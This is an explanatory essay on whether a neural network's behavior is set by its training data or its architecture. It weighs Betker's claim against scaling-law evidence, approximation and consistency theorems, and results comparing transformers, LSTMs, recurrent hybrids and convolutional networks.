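# Does data or architecture determine what a neural network learns? The versions of the claim and the evidence for each

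## What does it mean to say that data, not architecture, determines what a model learns?

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the calculation gives good answers on a set of examples. The people who build the network choose which examples to train it on and what form the calculation takes. Many researchers think that the examples determine how the trained model behaves and that the form of the calculation hardly matters.

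The plainest statement of this view is *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a five-paragraph blog post that James Betker wrote after almost a year at OpenAI. The post makes several claims without distinguishing them, although they need different evidence. Some terms are needed to separate these claims.

### The basic terms

The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) defines it as a map from parameters to functions, meaning that each set of values for the parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights) gives one function from inputs to outputs. For a language model, the input is the text so far, and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

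Most of the architectures in this dispute belong to a few families. A transformer compares each token directly with all earlier tokens, an operation called attention. A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and carries a fixed-size memory forward. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the classic recurrent design, and state-space models such as Mamba are modern ones. Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent layers. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, come up mainly in work on image generators.

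Language models are trained using a measure of error called cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model assigned it a probability of one half, and 2.30 nats if it assigned one tenth. Researchers normally report the loss on held-out text, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training.

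Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it for transformers at about six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with a billion parameters on twenty billion tokens of text takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that gives the loss as a function of compute, data or model size. Their scaling law for compute has an exponent of 0.050, which means that ten times the compute, used efficiently, multiplies the loss by 0.89.

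A finite set of examples never determines a single function. Someone who has seen 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, because each number doubles, or with 14, because the gaps grow by two. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the examples over others. Every learner needs one, because no single strategy generalizes on completely arbitrary data, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem and cited on this point in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Inductive bias comes from the architecture, but also from the training algorithm and the starting values of the weights. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many rules the data leave possible, and whether different architectures prefer the same ones.

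### The floor under the loss

Text is partly unpredictable. After "The winner was", many names could follow, and even a perfect model of how people write would lose something on the name that did. Write $p(y|x)$ for the true probability that token $y$ follows context $x$, and $q(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives it. Since $-\log q = -\log p + \log(p/q)$, averaging over the data gives

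$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y|x)]}_{\text{loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p(y|x)]}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\right]}_{\text{average KL divergence}}$$

The entropy is the irreducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that, for any model, the loss exactly equals this entropy plus the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, and that the entropy depends only on the task. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree on every context in the data. Architecture can therefore affect the loss only through the KL divergence.

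Two models can have the same loss on the same data and still behave differently. Suppose a context has two possible continuations, "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. The entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 nats. Model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, so its loss is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.592 nats. The extra 0.092 is the KL divergence. Model B gives "yes" a probability of 0.931, and its loss is also 0.592. Model A is underconfident and produces "no" in about 40 of every 100 samples, while Model B is overconfident and produces it in about 7.

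This could not happen at a loss of 0.500, the lowest possible loss, because only one set of predictions achieves it. Above that, many different sets of predictions give the same loss.

The floor is harder to determine than the formula suggests, partly because it depends on how much of the preceding text a model can use. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate entropy for each context length. This entropy falls as the context grows, so an architecture that can use only the last hundred tokens has a higher floor than one that can use more. The floor also can't be read off a model's loss. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that we can't tell how much of the loss on any given word is entropy and how much is excess without asking humans.

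### What Betker claimed

Betker based his post on his experience of training a great many generative models, where the similarities between runs had struck him. The post contains no measurements. Its central observation is that, with enough weights and training time, pretty much every model trained on a given dataset "converges to the same point".

If models converge at all, the "point" they converge to must be the function they compute, not a setting of the weights. A transformer and a convolutional network have no common list of weights to compare, and even within one architecture, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Taken strictly, the word "enough" makes this a claim about a limit.

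A few lines later, Betker drops these conditions and writes that behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", expressly excluding architecture, the choice of training algorithm and its settings. He presents this as an implication of the convergence, but it doesn't follow from convergence alone, because models can agree in the limit and differ everywhere short of it. It would follow if, as Betker says in passing, present models already approximate their datasets "to an incredible degree". In the formula above, the KL term would then already be so small that what remains of it makes no difference to behavior.

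That is a demanding empirical claim, because the loss is an average and can hide large errors in rare contexts. Suppose a model has a KL divergence of 2 nats, a large error, in a kind of context that accounts for one token in ten thousand. This adds only 0.0002 nats to the average loss, which is too little for anyone to notice, although a user who encountered that context might see the error immediately.

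Betker then adds that everything besides the dataset is a means of using compute efficiently to approximate it. This is a concession, because one architecture can then use compute more efficiently than another, and two architectures with the same compute budget can finish with different losses. On a natural reading of the sentence, the purpose of architecture research is to improve efficiency.

The post gives one concrete example. Betker writes that sufficiently large convolutional diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, produce the same images as generators that use transformers. This claim is about the outputs of actual, finite models, so it is much stronger than convergence in the limit, and researchers have since tested it. Betker concludes that "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset and not to a set of weights. That conclusion requires the claim to hold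 unconditionally for the models that companies sell.

### Earlier forms of the claim

Much of this idea was circulating well before 2023. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied a small problem, choosing between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". They trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times the largest training set in earlier work on the problem. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the corpus size and was still rising at a billion words. They concluded that the field should perhaps spend less on algorithms and more on text.

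They also measured how alike the learners became by counting how often one learner was right on the cases another got wrong. For the pair they compared, the figure fell from 26% after a million words of training to 16% after a billion. The learners grew more alike, but a thousandfold increase in data removed only a little over a third of this difference.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) fitted power laws to the fall in neural networks' loss as training data grows. On word prediction, the loss fell at almost exactly the same rate for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which have quite different internal structures, with an exponent of −0.0656 for both. Two speech recognizers with different designs also shared an exponent. Better architectures lowered the loss at every dataset size but did not make it fall faster with more data.

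So the slope, but not the height of the curve, looked like a property of the problem. When slopes are this shallow, a small difference in height corresponds to a large difference in the data needed. On a curve with an exponent of 0.0656, an architecture whose loss is 5% higher needs about 2.1 times as much data to catch up.

Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the shape of a transformer made little difference to its loss when the number of parameters was held roughly fixed. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Even a 3% difference in loss can matter, since by their own compute exponent it would be equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. Architecture also covers much more than the shape of a transformer. LSTMs trained on the same data with the same context length matched the transformers on tokens early in the context but fell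 behind on later ones.

Another of their results is a precursor to the idea that loss is all one needs to know. The transformers' loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, depended almost entirely on their loss on the training distribution. The model's depth and stage of training made no visible difference.

Researchers still disagree about where the exponents come from. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data from two measured properties of the text: how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context lengthens. Their prediction has no free parameters and fits small transformers on two datasets. They expect it to fail for shallow networks, for kernel methods (whose features stay fixed during training) and for n-gram models (which count short sequences of words), so even in their account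 the data determines the exponent only for a certain class of deep architectures.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose instead that generic mechanisms determine the exponents, regardless of the details of the data. For example, softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, would always make one part of the reducible loss fall as the inverse cube root of training time. The coefficients, which set the height of the curve, would depend on both data and architecture. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification. If it is right, the claim that data determine the scaling law is wrong about the exponents and only partly right about the coefficients.

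### Three versions

According to the *limit version*, as the amount of data, the size of the model and the length of training all grow without bound, the predictions of any sufficiently flexible architecture approach the true distribution on inputs that the data can contain. The predictions of different architectures therefore approach one another on those inputs. An architecture is sufficiently flexible if its weights can be set to approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired. Universal approximation theorems establish this for the usual families of architectures. Researchers often take the limit version for granted. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets its fitted curves by assuming that infinite data, model size and compute would allow an exact model of the distribution, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* makes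 much the same assumption in a footnote.

The *equal-compute version* is the claim that different architectures reach about the same loss when trained on the same dataset with the same finite compute budget. Fix a dataset and a set of architectures, and let $L_A(C)$ be the lowest loss that architecture $A$ reaches with compute $C$ when its users choose the model size and training length as well as they can. Then $L_A(C) \approx L_B(C)$ for any two architectures $A$ and $B$ in the set and every budget $C$ in the range at issue.

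This version of the claim has to specify which architectures it covers. It would be false if it covered all of them, because a network that ignores everything except the previous word will not perform as well as the others. Careful statements of the claim also include its conditions. For example, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly on vision tasks when compute, amount of data and training recipe all match. The compute-equivalent gain measures departures from the equal-compute version. It is the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, and it equals 1 if that version holds.

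For the *equal-loss version*, take two models with different architectures and the same training data, and suppose that their losses on held-out text are equal. Then they behave the same, however much compute each of them took. "Behave the same" can mean at least three things:

1. They get the same scores on other tasks. The scores may be accuracies on a benchmark or losses on another dataset. Researchers check the latter with loss-to-loss curves, which plot a model family's loss on one dataset against its loss on another, through training and across sizes. If this reading is right, the curves of different architectures coincide.
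2. They give the same answers on ordinary inputs, one by one, where an ordinary input is one of the kind that the training data contain.
3. They give the same answers on unfamiliar inputs, which are rare in the training data or absent from them.

Two models can have equal scores but give quite different answers. If each gets 80 of 100 questions right, they may both be right on as few as 60. Agreement on ordinary inputs also doesn't guarantee agreement on unfamiliar ones. The KL term weights each context by how often it occurs, so a context that never occurs contributes nothing to the loss, and inductive bias determines what the model does there.

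### How the versions relate

The equal-compute and equal-loss versions sound like two halves of one thought, but either can hold without the other.

Suppose architecture B does everything architecture A does, plus nine times as much extra arithmetic at every step, and discards the extra results. If both start with the same weights and train on the same data in the same order, they compute the same function after any number of steps. A model from A and a model from B with equal loss therefore behave as much alike as two equal-loss models from A, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But B needs ten times the compute to reach any given loss, so the equal-loss version of the claim holds for this pair and the equal-compute version fails.

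For the opposite case, suppose the training text is half prose and half code, and two architectures, A and B, reach the same average loss at every compute budget. At one budget, A has a loss of 2.6 nats on prose and 1.4 on code, while B has 3.0 on prose and 1.0 on code. Both average 2.0, so the equal-compute version of the claim holds, but anyone who wants a model for writing code will still prefer B.

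The limit version implies neither of the other two. Let A come within 0.1 nats of the floor after 10²⁰ operations and B only after 10²², with both closing in on the floor eventually. Their predictions agree in the limit, and at that loss B is a hundred times less efficient. They need not match at equal loss either. On the way down A can be underconfident where B is overconfident, as in the yes/no example, while both errors shrink toward nothing. (The equal-compute version doesn't imply the limit version, for that matter. Two architectures that can use only the last hundred tokens may level off together, above the floor that a longer context would allow.)

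Together, the equal-compute and equal-loss versions imply the much stronger claim that, at a given compute budget, the choice of architecture makes no difference to behavior. For finite models, this is about the most that "nothing else" can sensibly mean, since read literally the phrase would also exclude model size, which Betker lets back in with "enough weights". But he gives up the equal-compute version when he remarks on efficiency, so away from the limit only the equal-loss version remains. On that version, the data would determine what a model is like at a given loss, while architecture would determine how much compute it needs to get there.

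## What follows if data and model size are unlimited?

In the 1970s, statisticians proved a result much like the limit version of the claim. But it holds for too many learning methods, including some that nobody would use to build a language model.

For a model to reach the floor under the loss, its architecture must be able to express the true distribution, the data must single that distribution out from everything else the architecture can express, and training must find it. Let $f^*$ be the true distribution and $L(f)$ the expected loss of a function $f$ on new data. Let $f_H$ be the best function the architecture can compute at a given size, $\hat f$ the one that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f$ the one that training actually produces. Then

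$$L(\tilde f)-L(f^*) \;=\; \underbrace{L(f_H)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_H)}_{\text{estimation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{L(\tilde f)-L(\hat f)}_{\text{training gap}}$$

The left-hand side is the average KL divergence. The training gap can be negative, because a run that stops before reaching the best fit sometimes does better on new data. The best-known theorem about neural networks covers only the approximation gap.

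### What the architecture can express

In its classical form, the universal approximation theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, which computes

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $N$ is the number of neurons. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some choice of $N$ and weights keeps $g$ within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ throughout the region. Cybenko proved one of the first versions of this result in 1989, and Hornik and others proved similar versions at about the same time.

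This also holds for transformers, though less obviously, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token and compares tokens only in pairs. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved it in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*. A transformer with only two attention heads and four hidden neurons per layer can approximate any continuous function from sequences of $n$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, to sequences of the same shape, as long as the inputs stay in a bounded region, the network has enough layers and it receives each token's position. The error is averaged over the region, so it can still be large in small parts of it.

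The proof builds the network in stages. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, round the input to the corner of a small cube with side $\delta$. Attention layers then give each token a number that, with negligible exceptions, is unique to the whole rounded sequence. More feed-forward layers turn each of these numbers into the required output. The network is essentially a lookup table with one entry per cube, and it needs on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers. For ten tokens, each a single number rounded to one decimal place, that is about $10^{11}$ layers. Yun and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case if we know only that the function is continuous.

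Neither theorem involves any data. For any finite dataset, an architecture that can approximate everything can also fit all the examples and be wrong almost everywhere else. Making an architecture more flexible shrinks the approximation gap but can widen the estimation gap.

### Whether the data identify the function

Statisticians call a learning method universally consistent if its predictions approach the true ones as the data grow, whatever distribution the data come from. Let $m(x)$ be the true average outcome for input $x$, $m_n(x)$ the method's estimate from $n$ examples, and $\mu$ the distribution of the inputs. For squared error, the requirement is

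$$\mathbb{E}\int \big(m_n(x)-m(x)\big)^2\,\mu(dx)\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

for every distribution in which the outcome has finite variance. The true function doesn't have to be smooth, or even continuous.

Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that nearest-neighbor averaging has this property. To predict the outcome for a new input, this method finds the $k$ most similar inputs in the training data and averages their outcomes. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994), in *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates*, credit Stone with first pointing out that methods with this property exist. They require $k$ to grow without bound while $k/n$ shrinks to zero, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and the method also needs a sensible way to break ties. Setting $k=\sqrt n$ meets the conditions on $k$, so with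 a million examples the method would average the nearest thousand. As the data grow, these neighbors become a smaller fraction of the whole and so lie closer to the new input, while their growing number averages out the noise.

Stone's theorem covers whole conditional distributions as well as averages, so it applies to next-token prediction once fixed-length contexts are encoded as vectors. The estimated probability of "yes" is then the fraction of the $k$ most similar contexts that were followed by "yes". This method can give zero probability to a token that then occurs, which would make the cross-entropy loss infinite. Mixing in the uniform distribution over all tokens with a weight of 0.1% prevents this and adds at most about 0.001 nats to the loss in the limit.

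This model consists of a stored copy of the data and a measure of similarity, with no layers or weights, and it satisfies the limit version of the claim to within that 0.001 nats. *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020) lists other universally consistent methods, including kernel rules, which weight examples by their distance, and partitioning rules, which divide the space into cells and average within each. All these results apply to inputs with a finite number of dimensions. For infinite-dimensional inputs, nearest-neighbor rules need a further condition.

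The case for transformers is, if anything, less complete. In *Transformers Are Universally Consistent*, Ghosh, Bose and Das (2025) point out that universal approximation does not settle consistency, and they give a proof modeled on an earlier one for convolutional networks. The proof assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and it starts from the function that best fits the training data, without addressing whether training would find it. It therefore covers the approximation and estimation gaps but not the training gap. The preprint also uses the same letter for the number of tokens in a sequence and the sample size, which makes its convergence rate hard to interpret.

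The limit version of the claim that data determine behavior is as true of a program that looks up similar passages and counts what came next as it is of a transformer. The choice between the two still matters in practice, because Stone's theorem applies only in the limit of unlimited data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible contexts of 100 tokens, so the lookup program would usually find no close match.

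### How much data the limit requires

We can calculate how fast nearest-neighbor averaging approaches the true function if the inputs are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube and the function changes at a limited rate, so that nearby inputs have similar average outcomes.

1. The $k$ nearest of $n$ examples lie within a distance of roughly $(k/n)^{1/d}$.
2. Using neighbors in place of the input itself therefore adds a squared error of roughly $(k/n)^{2/d}$.
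3. The noise left after averaging $k$ outcomes adds roughly $1/k$.
4. The two errors balance when $k$ is about $n^{2/(2+d)}$, and the total squared error is then about $n^{-2/(2+d)}$.

Cutting the error by a factor of ten requires $10^{(2+d)/2}$ times as much data. For $d=2$ this is a factor of 100, but for $d=20$ it is $10^{11}$. Someone who started with a thousand examples in twenty dimensions would need a hundred trillion.

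No method can improve on the rate above if we assume only this limit on how fast the function changes. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, Stone derived the best achievable rate for functions with $p$ derivatives. The squared error falls as $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$, which for $p=1$ is the rate above. The exponent depends on $p$ as well as $d$. If the true function has ten derivatives, the best rate in twenty dimensions is $n^{-1/2}$, and cutting the error tenfold takes only 100 times the data. A method that exploits this smoothness therefore reduces the data needed for each tenfold cut in error by a factor of a billion. This requires an inductive bias toward smooth functions, and the advantage disappears if the true function is not that smooth.

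No classification method has a guaranteed rate of convergence that holds on every distribution. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that for any method and any sequence of positive numbers $a_n$ that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the method's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than $a_n$ for infinitely many training set sizes $n$. The sequence could be $1/\log_{10} n$, for example, which is still 0.083 after a trillion examples.

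In Devroye's theorem, the same distribution is bad at every sample size, as Devroye and Lugosi (1995) stress. Ordinary worst-case bounds allow a different bad distribution for each sample size, which leaves them open to the objection that a real problem doesn't change as the dataset grows. The theorem applies to transformers too. Any guarantee about how fast a learner approaches the limit therefore requires an assumption about the data, and architectures can differ in which assumptions they exploit.

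### A proven gap between two architectures

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that a fully connected network can need far more data than a convolutional network to learn the same task, even when it can express the same functions. A fully connected network links every neuron to every neuron in the next layer. If it is wide enough, it can imitate any convolutional network by setting the unwanted connections to zero and repeating the same weights at every position.

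In their main task, each input is a list of $2d$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The label is +1 if the sum of squares of the first $d$ numbers is larger than that of the last $d$, and −1 otherwise. To bring its error below a certain fixed level, a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $d^2$. The number a two-layer convolutional network needs depends on the accuracy required but not on $d$. The ratio between the two therefore grows without limit as the inputs get longer.

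The lower bound holds for fully connected networks of any depth and width, provided that rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way doesn't change the training algorithm's predictions or, if training involves chance, their probabilities. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method for neural networks, has this property when the first layer's weights start as independent draws from one normal distribution. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of these starting weights, and each training update to them rotates with the data.

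A simpler task in the same paper shows why this symmetry is a disadvantage. Each input has $d$ coordinates. One is +1 or −1, the rest are zero, and the label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. A person would see the rule after a few examples, but a rotation-symmetric algorithm can use a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. If there are fewer than $d/2$ training examples, then at least half the time the new input's nonzero coordinate was zero in all of them. Its inner products are then all zero, whether the right answer is +1 or −1, so the algorithm can only guess, and its overall error is at least 25%.

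In the main task, too, nothing in the algorithm distinguishes the actual axes from any rotated set, so it has to be able to learn every rotated version of the rule. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, so there are a great many versions, and each label supplies at most one bit of information about which is right. The convolutional network has the axes built in. It pools blocks of neighboring inputs, and if the blocks match the two halves of the list, it has little left to learn except which half counts as positive.

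The architecture suits this task very well, and the theorem doesn't establish how often that happens with real data. Li and colleagues also found a sizeable gap on ordinary photographs, labeled by whether the first color channel had a larger norm than the second. The networks in the theorem are also trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer that most language models use, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. It still treats the input coordinates interchangeably, and Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for such algorithms. The task in that proof is to tell whether two white pixels in a row of $d$ black ones are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reduce its expected error to 25%. With 10,000 pixels, that means at least 1,000 examples, whereas a two-layer convolutional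 network that fits nine examples has at least a 99% chance of learning the rule exactly.

### Where the limit version fails or is silent

Universal consistency, like the loss, depends only on inputs that occur in the training distribution, so a consistent method can predict anything on other inputs. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome always equals the input. For an input of 3, nearest-neighbor averaging predicts about 1, while a method that extends the trend predicts 3. Even with unlimited data from the training distribution, where both methods predict perfectly, their predictions for 3 still differ.

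It's not clear how much of this applies to text, because any string of words arguably has some tiny chance of appearing on the internet, in which case nothing is strictly outside the distribution. But a context with a probability of $10^{-15}$ turns up about once in a quadrillion contexts, so in practice the data don't determine what a model should do there.

The limit version can also fail on inputs that are ordinary except for their length. Yun and colleagues fix the sequence length in advance, and the number of layers in their construction grows with that length. A real transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before producing the next token.

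This matters for state tracking, such as working out where a ball under one of five cups ends up after a long list of instructions like "swap the first and fourth cups". *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that transformers can't robustly represent such tasks, because the tasks require sequential computation. The proofs depend on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. A deep enough transformer could handle any given number of swaps, but a transformer of fixed depth will fail beyond some number of swaps, however wide it is and however much data it has.

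Some recurrent networks don't have this problem. The one that Merrill and colleagues use, Gated DeltaNet, keeps its memory in a matrix. At each token, before it adds new information, it multiplies this matrix by

$$\alpha\,(I-2\beta\,kk^\top)$$

where $k$ is a vector of length one, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and all of them depend on the token. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be very close to 1, and let $k$ have the entry $1/\sqrt2$ in position $i$, $-1/\sqrt2$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The multiplication then swaps columns $i$ and $j$ of the memory, which is just what the cup problem calls for. The factor of 2 matters a great deal. Without it, the same operation would replace both columns with their average, and the layer would lose track of which cup had the ball.

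Recurrent networks have a different limitation, a fixed-size memory, which makes copying and recall difficult. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random token carries about 15.6 bits, so a network with a million bits of memory can't reproduce a random sequence of more than about 64,000 tokens, no matter how it was trained. Attention keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrid models can solve some formal problems, related to evaluating computer code, that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet networks can solve alone.

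For texts of unbounded length, whether an architecture is "sufficiently flexible" depends on what can grow. A transformer that gets wider but never deeper doesn't qualify, and neither does a recurrent network with a fixed memory.

### Whether the right data can replace architecture

A transformer can get around its difficulty with the cups by writing down where the ball is after every swap. Each new position then depends only on the previous one and the next instruction, so a long sequential computation becomes a series of easy predictions. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) turned this idea into perhaps the strongest theoretical argument that architecture matters little.

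Malach studies about the simplest language model possible. It scores each candidate token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' features, using separate weights for each position, and outputs the token with the highest score. In a single step, this linear predictor can't compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It can if it first writes an intermediate token $z$, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and then outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2-2z$ is at least 1. Both steps only compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The nonlinearity comes from choosing one token and feeding it back as input.

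The same trick works in general. A threshold circuit is a network of gates, each of which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Malach proves that a linear predictor can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can compute, by writing one token per gate. Threshold circuits can reproduce any efficient computer program with only a polynomial increase in size, so the linear predictor can reproduce any such program too. Because there are efficient algorithms for learning linear predictors, Malach also shows that for every such program there is a dataset from which one of these algorithms learns an approximation to it. The argument therefore covers estimation and training, whereas universal approximation covers only approximation. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on suitable data, and not necessarily from the architecture.

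The proof requires data that spell out the intermediate steps. Its dataset comes from running a predictor that already carries out the desired program and recording every token it writes. Whoever prepares such a dataset needs the program, or a large supply of worked solutions from someone who has it. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens the length complexity, and says that the difficulty of learning has not gone away. Longer chains also require more examples to reach the same accuracy. If $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ examples are enough to learn a single step with error $\varepsilon$ and a probability of failure $\delta$, a chain of $T$ steps needs $m(\varepsilon/T,\delta/T)$. For a chain of 1,000 steps to be right 99% of the time, this means learning each step to an error of 0.001%.

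Architecture still matters in Malach's own example of parity, because how much the data must spell out depends on the predictor. The task is to say whether an unknown subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones. Variants of gradient descent need a number of steps exponential in $n$ to learn this from inputs and answers alone. With intermediate tokens, a linear predictor learns it efficiently, and the number of extra tokens grows only as the logarithm of $n$. Malach also considers predictors that can work out the parity of up to $k$ bits in one step. These need about $n/k$ tokens, but the computation needed to learn each step grows roughly as $(n/k)^k$. For 100 bits, raising $k$ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of tokens from about 50 to 10 but raises $(n/k)^k$ from 2,500 to ten billion.

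Malach's experiments are suggestive but don't isolate the effect of architecture. Malach trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that showed the full working. On pairs of numbers it had not seen in training, it got 96.9% exactly right, the same as a published figure for Goat, a transformer with seven billion parameters trained for arithmetic. GPT-4 scored 5.3% at the time. But Malach's training text had more intermediate steps than Goat's, used special tokens for products such as 3×5, and padded numbers with zeros to align them. A transformer with 70 million parameters trained on the same kind of text got only 72% of individual digits right, possibly because of its size.

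Malach also trained a linear model with about 162 million parameters on short children's stories, which had no intermediate steps written out. GPT-4 graded the model's stories slightly below those of TS-1M, one of the smallest transformers in use, on grammar, creativity, consistency and plot. The grades varied a lot from story to story, so the difference may not be real, but the linear model, despite its size, still had trouble matching TS-1M.

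Malach's theorem also doesn't imply that the dataset determines what a model learns. Under the theorem, for every program there is some dataset from which a simple predictor can learn it. Betker claims that, for any given dataset, all architectures learn the same thing. That claim fails for a dataset that contains all of the roughly one million 20-bit strings, each followed only by its parity. A lookup table gets every parity right, but a linear predictor will always get some wrong, however long it trains.

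## Do different architectures reach the same loss with the same compute?

Different architectures generally need different amounts of compute to reach the same loss, but recent transformers and hybrids mostly fall within a factor of two of one another. LSTMs need about eight times as much as transformers at very small compute budgets, and the gap seems to widen as budgets grow. It is harder to tell whether such gaps stay constant or widen, because that takes careful training over a wide range of budgets.

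### Three strengths of the claim

Researchers usually describe the lowest loss an architecture reaches with compute $C$ by the formula

$$L(C)=E+a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the loss falls, and the coefficient $a$ sets how high the curve lies. "Different architectures reach the same loss with the same compute" can then mean any of the following, from strongest to weakest:

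1. Their curves are identical, with the same $E$, $a$ and $\alpha$.
2. They share $E$ and $\alpha$ but not $a$, so one architecture always needs the same multiple of another's compute.
3. They share only $E$.

Only identical curves satisfy the equal-compute version as defined earlier. A shared $E$ adds little to the limit version, since it puts no bound on how much extra compute an architecture may need to approach $E$. The current dispute is about the middle claim, that architecture generally affects only the constants. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) calls this the conventional wisdom and argues against it.

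### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose architecture A follows $E+aC^{-\alpha}$ and a better architecture B follows $E+bC^{-\beta}$. If A spends $C$, then B reaches the same loss with a smaller amount $C_B$, where

$$b\,C_B^{-\beta}=a\,C^{-\alpha}\quad\Rightarrow\quad C_B=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The compute-equivalent gain of B over A is the ratio of the two budgets:

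$$G(C)=\frac{C}{C_B}=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents match, the gain is $(a/b)^{1/\alpha}$, which doesn't depend on $C$. With $\alpha=0.05$, an architecture with a 5% higher coefficient needs $1.05^{20}\approx 2.7$ times as much compute to reach the same loss, at every budget.

If B has the larger exponent, the gain grows as $C^{1-\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.06$ it grows as $C^{1/6}$, so a thousand times more compute multiplies it by about 3.2. A gain of 2 at $10^{20}$ operations would become 6.3 at $10^{23}$. (Here $C$ is the budget of the weaker architecture. Over a thousandfold increase in B's own budget, the gain would grow by a factor of 4.)

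Both cases assume that A and B have the same loss floor $E$. If B's floor were lower, B could reach losses that A could not reach with any amount of compute, and the gain at those losses would be infinite.

### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the clearest sign that scaling exponents differ between architectures. They trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, they fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

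The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. With these exponents, the formula above implies that this ratio grows as $C^{0.28}$, or by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and estimate a ratio of about 77.

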